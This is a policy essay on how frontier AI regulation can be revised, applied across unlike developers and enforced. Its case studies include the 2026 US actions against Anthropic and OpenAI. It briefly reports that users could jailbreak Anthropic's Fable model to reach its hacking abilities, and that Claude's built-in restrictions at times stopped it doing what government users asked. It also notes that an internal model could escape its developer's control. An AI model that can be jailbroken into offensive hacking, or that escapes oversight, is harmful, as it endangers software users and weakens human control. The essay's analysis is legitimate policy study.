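The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation. Under the Commission's *Article 51*, it must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does so by a delegated act, a measure that lets it adjust limited parts of a law. Under the Commission's *Article 97*, it consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

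The objection period also gives developers notice, because they see the final text at least three months before it takes effect unless both bodies say early that they will not object. The criterion is weaker, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and an advancing frontier is a reason to raise it. A developer just below 10^25 FLOP therefore knows that the threshold may move, but not in which direction.

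In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the act's definitions, which the Legislature must then pass a bill to adopt. The recommendations are yearly, and the first are due by 1 January 2027. According to the text on Public.Law, the department must consider input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes. Because most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year, a change recommended in January 2027 would probably not bind anyone until January 2028. This gives companies ample notice and keeps elected legislators in control, but frontier AI can change a lot in a year.

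The promises in a developer's own safety framework can change much faster. A large developer in California must review its framework at least once a year. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, according to the statutory text from Counsel Stack. The public may therefore learn of a weaker promise a month after the company adopted it.

After taking comments, American federal agencies normally have to wait 30 days between publishing a final rule and applying it. LawAI lists several ways around this, including interim rules that take effect before the agency receives comments. Export controls on AI chips show why officials want such rules. After the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia modified its products to fall outside the limits and kept selling to China. A year later the department announced an interim rule to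 cover the modified chips. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". That threat deters evasion, but it also means a company can no longer rely on the published limits to know what it may sell.

ARI's blueprint would have the regulator review the compute threshold and the minimum safety standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' published commitments and research, technical analysis from CAISI, independent safety research, and the combined findings of its examiners. Developers would know when to expect the next standard, though not what it would require.

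Developers might rush releases to beat a review date, and new dangers will emerge between reviews. ARI would therefore require developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and within four business days of any material change. Emergency powers would cover dangers that the standards did not yet address. However, a fixed date does not guarantee a serious review. LawAI notes that agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality.

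A sunset clause forces a larger review. ARI's scheme would expire nine years after enactment, a date known from the start, unless Congress renewed it. Officials would review its functions at staggered times in the later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each function before the scheme expired. But a developer that disliked the rules would only need to stop Congress from acting in the ninth year, which is much easier than winning a repeal. The EU chose the opposite default for the Commission's power to amend the threshold. That power lasts five years and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

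### Whether a floor that never falls can correct a mistake

Under ARI's plan, the regulator could relax a technical requirement when revising the rules if safety science had advanced, but it could not give the public a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle. It could add areas of risk but not remove any listed in the statute. ARI wants to stop developers from retreating from their commitments, as they can when they write their own.

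Under this floor, the regulator could correct some mistakes. Suppose it forbids the release of any model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure by more than 2 percentage points. If researchers later find that the test used an unrealistically easy procedure, the regulator can replace the test and keep the limit. But if they find that 5 points would have been safe enough, the regulator cannot raise the limit, however much useful medical research it blocks. Congress would have to amend the statute or let it expire. Even replacing the test could lead to a lawsuit, because an opponent could argue that the margin has been lowered if more models pass the new test.

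American drinking water law has had a similar floor since 1996. The Environmental Protection Agency must review each standard at least every six years, and any revision must maintain or increase the protection of health. In 2025 the agency announced that it would rescind limits it had set a year earlier on several PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and environmental groups objected that the law forbade this. Such a floor helps protect standards from a new administration that simply wants weaker rules, but it also makes it harder for an administration to correct a real error.

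The floor may affect behaviour before anyone makes a mistake, because a regulator that can never lower a standard has a reason to set it cautiously low at first. Developers also have a reason to hide what safeguards they could achieve, because under ARI's plan demonstrating a stronger one can prompt the regulator to require more of everyone in the next cycle. A better design would let the regulator lower a margin if it published its evidence, an independent scientific panel agreed, and the change took effect only after a year's delay. That would keep most of the protection against lobbying without making errors permanent.

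### New duties on old models

Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes after releasing it. Regulators will therefore want to impose new duties on models that already exist. Whether such a duty is retroactive depends on which of the developer's actions it governs.

The leading American case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A co-worker had sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf at a Texas plant, and she lost her suit because the law then did not allow damages. While her appeal was pending, Congress changed the law to allow them. The Supreme Court held that she could not benefit from the change. Under the Court's test, if a new law "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment", courts presume that it does not apply to those events unless Congress has clearly said so. But a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets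 someone's plans. The Court's example was a ban on gambling, which harms a person who has begun to build a casino but governs only future gambling.

A trained but unreleased model is like the unfinished casino. A new duty to test it before release is prospective because the release has not happened yet, and a duty to stop offering a released model applies to future sales. A fine for having trained the model last year without a test that no law then required would be retroactive. California defines a frontier developer as one that *has trained* a large model, but the duties are still prospective because they concern what the company does next. Agencies have less freedom than Congress here, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that they cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly lets them.

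Even Congress faces some limits on retroactive laws, as *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) showed. In 1992, Congress rescued the health funds of retired coal miners by charging companies that had once employed them. Eastern had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965, years before the industry's agreements promised miners lifetime care. Officials nevertheless assigned it more than 1,000 retirees, at a likely cost of $50 million to $100 million. Five justices found the charge to Eastern unconstitutional but could not agree on the reason. Four called it a taking of property because it put a severe and disproportionate burden on a limited class of companies that could not have anticipated it. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought it violated due process instead.

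The case is a weak precedent because no single line of reasoning won a majority, but the worry about a "limited class" fits frontier developers closely. A law that charged five companies today for the social costs of models they lawfully released years ago would invite the same challenge. A law that charged each company only for harm its own models had caused would be safer. In 1976 the Court had upheld a law that made coal companies pay for black lung disease in former miners, because the work had caused the disease.

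A lawful duty can still be unfair if it arrives without warning, so legislatures add transition periods. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. For models released after the 2025 date, developers had to comply at once, but the European Commission could not impose fines for the first year. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that during that year the Commission would treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented all of it.

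Two years to comply is generous, since developers may withdraw many older models before the deadline. Some duties for the remaining models concern work that was finished long ago. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission as acknowledging that developers "may face various challenges" in meeting the deadline. The Commission's guidelines do not require developers to retrain a model where they cannot redo past work.

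The Act exempts most older high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, until someone significantly changes their design. That would be a poor rule for frontier models, because a developer could keep a dangerous one on sale indefinitely. A model's risks can also change while its design stays the same, for example when its developer connects it to new tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) criticises the EU's product-safety standards for assuming that the properties that matter are known when a product goes on the market. A fixed deadline, like the one the Act sets for general-purpose models, limits how long the rules rely on that assumption.

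The EU has also shown that a revision can come too late even when it helps companies. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the law postponing them was published only on 24 July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies that prepared on time had spent money early, while those that counted on a delay benefited, so more companies may wait next time.

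### A model trained in January

Suppose a developer trains a model in January, a regulator changes its safety standard on 1 June, and the developer plans to release the model on 15 August. The old standard required one test of whether the model helps novices make biological weapons. The new standard adds a harder test and requires developers to remove certain papers about pathogens from their training data.

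In January, the developer needs to know whether the rules cover its model, what the current standard requires and when the regulator may next change it. If the law sets a review for June, the developer should expect a different standard at release from the one in force during training, and allow time for more tests. The developer cannot be expected to anticipate the new requirement for training data unless the regulator has already published a draft.

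By June, the developer could meet the data requirement only by retraining the model from scratch, perhaps for more than $100 million. A court applying *Landgraf* might still call the requirement prospective, because it governs a future release. It would be fairer to apply it only to training runs that begin after the draft appears, and to let developers of older models meet the same aim through safeguards that pass the harder test.

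The harder test can fairly apply to the August release if there is time to run it. The developer has 75 days between 1 June and the release on 15 August. If the test takes six weeks, 33 days remain to fix any problems it finds, but if it takes twelve weeks, the developer cannot finish in time. The usual federal waiting period of 30 days would end on 1 July, so a regulator could obey the law and still give the developer too little time. The regulator should base the starting date on how long the test takes. The developer would face less of a surprise in the EU, where a delegated act adopted on 1 June could not normally take effect before September, or in California, where changing the definitions would need a new statute.

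The regulator should judge the August release by the standard it published in June, even if its staff now favour a stricter one. If staff discover an urgent danger in July, they should use an emergency power that a court can review instead of quietly reinterpreting the standard. The developer has a weaker complaint about short notice if its own tests revealed the danger in February and it told nobody.

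If the standard changes again in October, the regulator can require new tests or restrictions on the released model after a reasonable period, but it should not penalise the developer for sales in September. It also cannot sensibly order the developer to recall a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers, because nobody could comply.

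## Applying one rule to unlike firms

A developer can easily obey an order to withdraw a model if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if customers have downloaded it. An order that treats two developers alike on paper can therefore affect them very differently. Frontier developers differ in so many ways like this that few of them have a close match.

### Which differences matter

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in 1982 that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone says which features make cases alike. For safety rules, a reasonable answer is that a difference counts if it changes the danger a developer creates or what the developer can do about it. Applied to the main differences among developers, that test gives roughly these results:

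| Difference | What it can justify | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Less paperwork and longer deadlines for a small firm | A lower safety limit for an equally dangerous model |
| Open weights | More testing before release | A ban on open release whatever the tests show |
| Home country | Security checks where a foreign government could compel the firm's help | A stricter limit for an identical model with no such exposure |
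| Government contracts | Extra reliability and security terms in the contract | Leniency for a supplier, or punishment for declining to sell |
| In-house use | Controls on what the model can reach inside the company | An exemption from testing because no customer uses the model |

Open weights are the most contested of these. An open-weight developer publishes the numbers its model learned in training, so anyone can run and modify the model. The developer then cannot cut off an abusive user, and outsiders can often remove the safeguards with a little more training. A rule requiring models to stay safe after foreseeable modification would therefore block more open releases than closed ones, even though the test is the same. Open developers can fairly reply that outside researchers learn more when they can inspect and modify a model's weights. A legislature might accept somewhat more risk for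 that benefit, but it has no reason to test an open model as if nobody could modify it.

Rules can easily overlook models used only in-house. Suppose two developers train equally capable models, and one sells access while the other keeps its model for AI research. A duty triggered by release binds only the seller, even though either model could escape its developer's control. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

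### When each firm writes its own rule

California's law lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. A breach can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Officials thus apply the same rule to every large developer, but what each one must do depends on the framework it wrote.

Suppose Firm A promises six tests before each release and Firm B promises two, and each firm has a 5% chance of mishandling any one test. The chance of at least one breach per model is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, for A and 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10%, for B. A is more than twice as likely to break the law, even though it tests three times as much. B could lower its risk further by promising only "appropriate" testing, which is hard to breach.

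In February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without facing this allegation.

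American privacy law has worked in a similar way for decades. The Federal Trade Commission has often acted against companies for breaking promises they chose to publish, so a company that promised its users little faced less risk of enforcement. In 2014, for example, the agency charged Snapchat with falsely telling users that their messages would disappear.

One defence of the Californian approach is that developers benefit from their promises, which win them customers and help them argue against stricter regulation. That is a good reason to enforce the promises, but it doesn't justify leaving the most careful firm with the greatest legal exposure.

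A common minimum standard, the usual remedy proposed, would protect the public from weak frameworks but still leave a firm worse off for having a strong one. If the law required four tests of everyone, B would have to add tests, and its chance of a breach would rise to about 19%. A's would still be 26%, and A could match B's by deleting its two extra tests. Even a minimum that can only rise will trail the most ambitious developer's framework. Officials would also still have to interpret the minimum the same way for every firm.

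A legislature could fix most of this by fining firms that breach the minimum and requiring them to be truthful about anything they publicly commit to beyond it. A firm could then drop an extra test if it announced the change before release, and would owe a penalty only if it hid the change.

### Foreign developers and downloaded models

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission will struggle to collect from a company with no assets in Europe and no wish to do business there.

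Italy faced this problem in January 2025, when its data protection authority asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot how they handled personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the model's weights. A developer that gives its models away may also earn too little to reach California's upper tier.

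Governments can instead regulate the companies that distribute foreign models, as Congress did with the companies that distribute TikTok. A bank or hospital that wants reliable hosting and legal protection will mostly comply with such rules, but a criminal with a copy of the weights will ignore them.

Domestic developers will complain that the rules bind only them. Weak enforcement abroad is discriminatory only if officials could do more, such as act against a foreign firm's local distributors, and choose not to. The complaint is stronger as an argument that the rules do little good, because stopping a domestic firm from releasing a model protects few people if anyone can download an equally dangerous foreign one.

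### How slowly outcomes reveal bias

Suppose an honest enforcer oversees five equally exposed developers, and chance alone decides which one next earns a penalty. The first penalty falls on some firm, and each later one has a one-in-five chance of hitting the same firm. The chance that all of *k* penalties hit one firm is therefore

(1/5)^(k−1),

which is 20% for two penalties, 4% for three and 0.8% for four. Two penalties against one company prove almost nothing. Three look suspicious, but only if the firms really are equally exposed. If one developer makes half of all releases and the other four share the rest equally, the chance that three penalties fall on the same firm rises to about 13%.

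An even record doesn't prove fairness either. If five penalties fall at random among five firms, the chance that each firm gets one is less than 4%, so an enforcer with that record may be taking turns.

Now suppose the enforcer aims half of its penalties at one company it dislikes. An observer who accepts at most a 5% risk of a false accusation would have to wait until that company had received at least five of ten penalties. At two penalties a year, ten penalties take five years, and even then the company would have received five or more only about 62% of the time.

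Published reasons can reveal bias much sooner. If an enforcer fines one developer for filing an incident report three days late, and its files show that it excused a rival for the same delay, those two cases are enough to raise the question of bias.

### The class of one

American constitutional law offers a remedy to a person whom officials single out. Grace Olech asked her Illinois village to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. Olech said officials resented a lawsuit she had won against them. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that she could sue as a "class of one" if officials had intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis.

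A frontier developer would find such a claim hard to win because it would have to identify a rival in a similar position, and few developers have one. Courts also accept almost any plausible reason for different treatment as rational. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result in *Olech* partly because the plaintiff had alleged ill will. He thought this added factor would keep ordinary zoning disputes from becoming constitutional cases.

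In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court narrowed the doctrine by barring public employees from bringing class-of-one claims. It reasoned that some decisions depend on individual judgement, and gave the example of a police officer who can stop only one of many speeding drivers. At least one federal appeals court has extended that reasoning to government contractors. An AI regulator would probably argue that its decisions about models also depend on individual judgement. In Europe, a company has a general right to equal treatment, but it cannot escape a lawful fine by showing that a rival unlawfully avoided one.

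A company may do better to claim that officials retaliated against its speech, because it then has to prove their motive but doesn't need to find a nearly identical company to compare itself with. Anthropic made this kind of claim in 2026.

### The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare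 reliably, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that no vendor should have a veto over lawful military operations. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also raised the opposite possibility, of compelling the company under the Defense Production Act to supply Claude because it was essential.

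Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designations followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract. The next morning Michael emailed Anthropic about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

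### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had used two similar statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, extract data from or otherwise manipulate information technology |
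| Warning to the firm | No statutory duty to give one; officials report to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which officials can delay if the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had abandoned its main argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was a lack of trust in Anthropic, which Michael's memo had linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

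Lin held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process by giving no warning. She also held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage, not an open refusal to accept a contract term. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department had described the § 3252 designation much more narrowly in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

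The government did better in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, so the department could not be sure that the model would perform. Katsas held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation.

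Lin had read the same incidents differently. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive questioned how the military was using Claude, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

The judges also disagreed about the hearing. Hegseth had invoked the exception for urgent cases, and Katsas found it enough that the department notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued. The D.C. Circuit had required more for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker. In August, as Lin noted, it had held that the Pentagon owed Hesai notice and a chance to reply before listing it as a Chinese military company,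 although it left the listing in place.

The government's best argument is about reliability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) stressed the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government. An army cannot base its plans on a tool that might not carry out an order. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

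These worries apply to every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic refused the clause that other suppliers accepted, which is a sound reason to buy from someone else. But the refusal is weak evidence of a sabotage risk, because a company planning sabotage would have signed the clause and kept quiet. The words "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" in the 2018 statute, § 4713, give the majority's reading some support. But if built-in refusals count as a supply-chain risk, officials could exclude almost any AI company and would need some other reason to choose which. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

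Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the two rulings concern different statutes, the second did not overturn the first. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

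The exclusion has stayed in force. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the litigation database Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That fairly describes Anthropic's losses but leaves out the effect on other developers, who learned what might happen to them if they disagreed publicly.

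The federal government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, with this designation and with an export-control order on its Fable 5 model. Two actions aimed at random among five firms would hit the same firm a fifth of the time, so counting cases would not have revealed the problem. The officials' own posts and emails are much better evidence of it.

### Making unequal treatment visible

An enforcer should publish how it calculates penalties before it imposes any. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does this in five steps, which include removing any profit from the breach, setting a figure for its seriousness and adjusting for how the firm behaved. An AI regulator could follow the same method and reduce the penalty for a developer that finds and reports its own breach, so that careful firms are not worse off for checking. It should also scale penalties to revenue. California's maximum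 penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.005% for one earning $20 billion.

Each decision should compare the case with the closest earlier ones, including those in which the enforcer took no action, and explain any difference in treatment. It would be better to publish the companies' names than to remove them, since anyone in the industry could guess them. A confidential annex, which a court could read, would contain only dangerous technical details and trade secrets.

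Officials who buy AI from a company should have no part in deciding whether it is dangerous. The Pentagon's regulations already required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a § 3252 designation, but the official negotiating the contract made the assessment instead. Breaking such a rule needs to have a consequence. For instance, a designation could have no effect until the right office has signed the assessment.

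Keeping enforcement out of politics is harder. California's attorney general is an elected politician, and the US Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect the heads of federal agencies from dismissal. Congress could still restrict what politicians may ask of an enforcer. A 1998 law makes it a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. A similar law could forbid them to request or block action against a particular AI developer.

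## Orders to one company without a published rule

A law against political requests about a particular developer would have covered much of what federal officials did in the summer of 2026. At President Trump's direction, the commerce secretary made Anthropic take its two best models offline, and White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next release. Neither company could look up how dangerous a model had to be before officials would stop it.

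### Executive Order 14409

The administration had planned a voluntary scheme. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials prepared an order on testing such models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump put off signing it because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Lobbying reportedly cut the testing period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

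He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and a voluntary framework for testing the strongest ones. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how skilled a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

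The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers only that section, and elsewhere the order preserves every power that departments already have by law. Companies also have no right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under an older statute ten days later without formally breaking the order, though a developer who had read it as a promise of no licensing had reason to feel misled.

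### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using its hacking abilities. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent two days later that users could "jailbreak" the models (use prompts to get past their safeguards). Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

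The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the danger.

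Lutnick's order formally restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone worldwide. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei phoned Lutnick that night and told him the models would have to come down, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to David Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access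 the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic answered that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without any bypass. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem.

Both accounts could be partly true. A technique that finds only minor flaws in a demonstration may find worse ones when skilled people use it, and government testers later rejected Anthropic's first fixes. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same work unaided, taking Fable offline protected hardly anyone.

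Officials also complained about the company's conduct, telling Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear in advance that Fable would be the order's first test case. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a demand to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

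A company's response to a warning affects risk, because a developer that dismisses a real flaw is more dangerous than one that fixes it. But a company can't violate an order that is voluntary. One person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix", from which a rival could learn only to be agreeable.

### How the models came back, and OpenAI's turn

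The engineers Anthropic sent to Washington argued that the company had already solved the problem, but the government's testers at CAISI and the NSA wanted more. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to a second letter. He reserved the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day.

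Fable returned with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and sent some routine coding work to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and resources for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

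Meanwhile, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials approved customers case by case during the preview, and the criteria for approval were unclear.

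In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The company got what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called a "green light" on 7 July and opened the model to the public on 9 July. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent.

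OpenAI held daily technical talks with officials while Anthropic was still negotiating, but a source told Axios that OpenAI did not know what Anthropic and the officials were discussing. It therefore could not tell whether officials were asking more or less of it than of Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The next day, it showed the details to more than ten companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, at a closed meeting, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The national cyber director, Bessent and Lutnick jointly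 led the work on the framework.

The plan leaves out open-weight models, at least for now (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). This is odd if the reason for testing is danger, since open models are the hardest to control after release. The exemption makes sense only while open models remain well behind the frontier in hacking ability.

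In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that keeping it secret favours the large companies that have read it, since officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. The executive order reduces this advantage slightly by letting any developer ask about its own model, but a newcomer planning a training run doesn't yet have a model to ask about.

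On 30 September, six developers signed a separate set of White House commitments on audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described them as a continuation of self-regulation. A week later, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the testing framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

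### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter. American export law lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, and the public gets no chance to comment. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese buyers, and has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

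Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found some factual basis for that concern but no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in every country. The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether his department had followed the consultation and public notice procedure in the same statute.

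Even if both provisions apply, something has to be exported. A Fable user sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, and never receives the model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that officials might be trying to control:

| What officials might control | Why it might be an export | Why that may not support the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | They stay on Anthropic's servers, so the control would reach only foreign staff who handle them |
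| Dangerous answers | Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattack | Lutnick restricted the whole model, harmless answers included |
| Any access to the running model | A foreign rival could ask it a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

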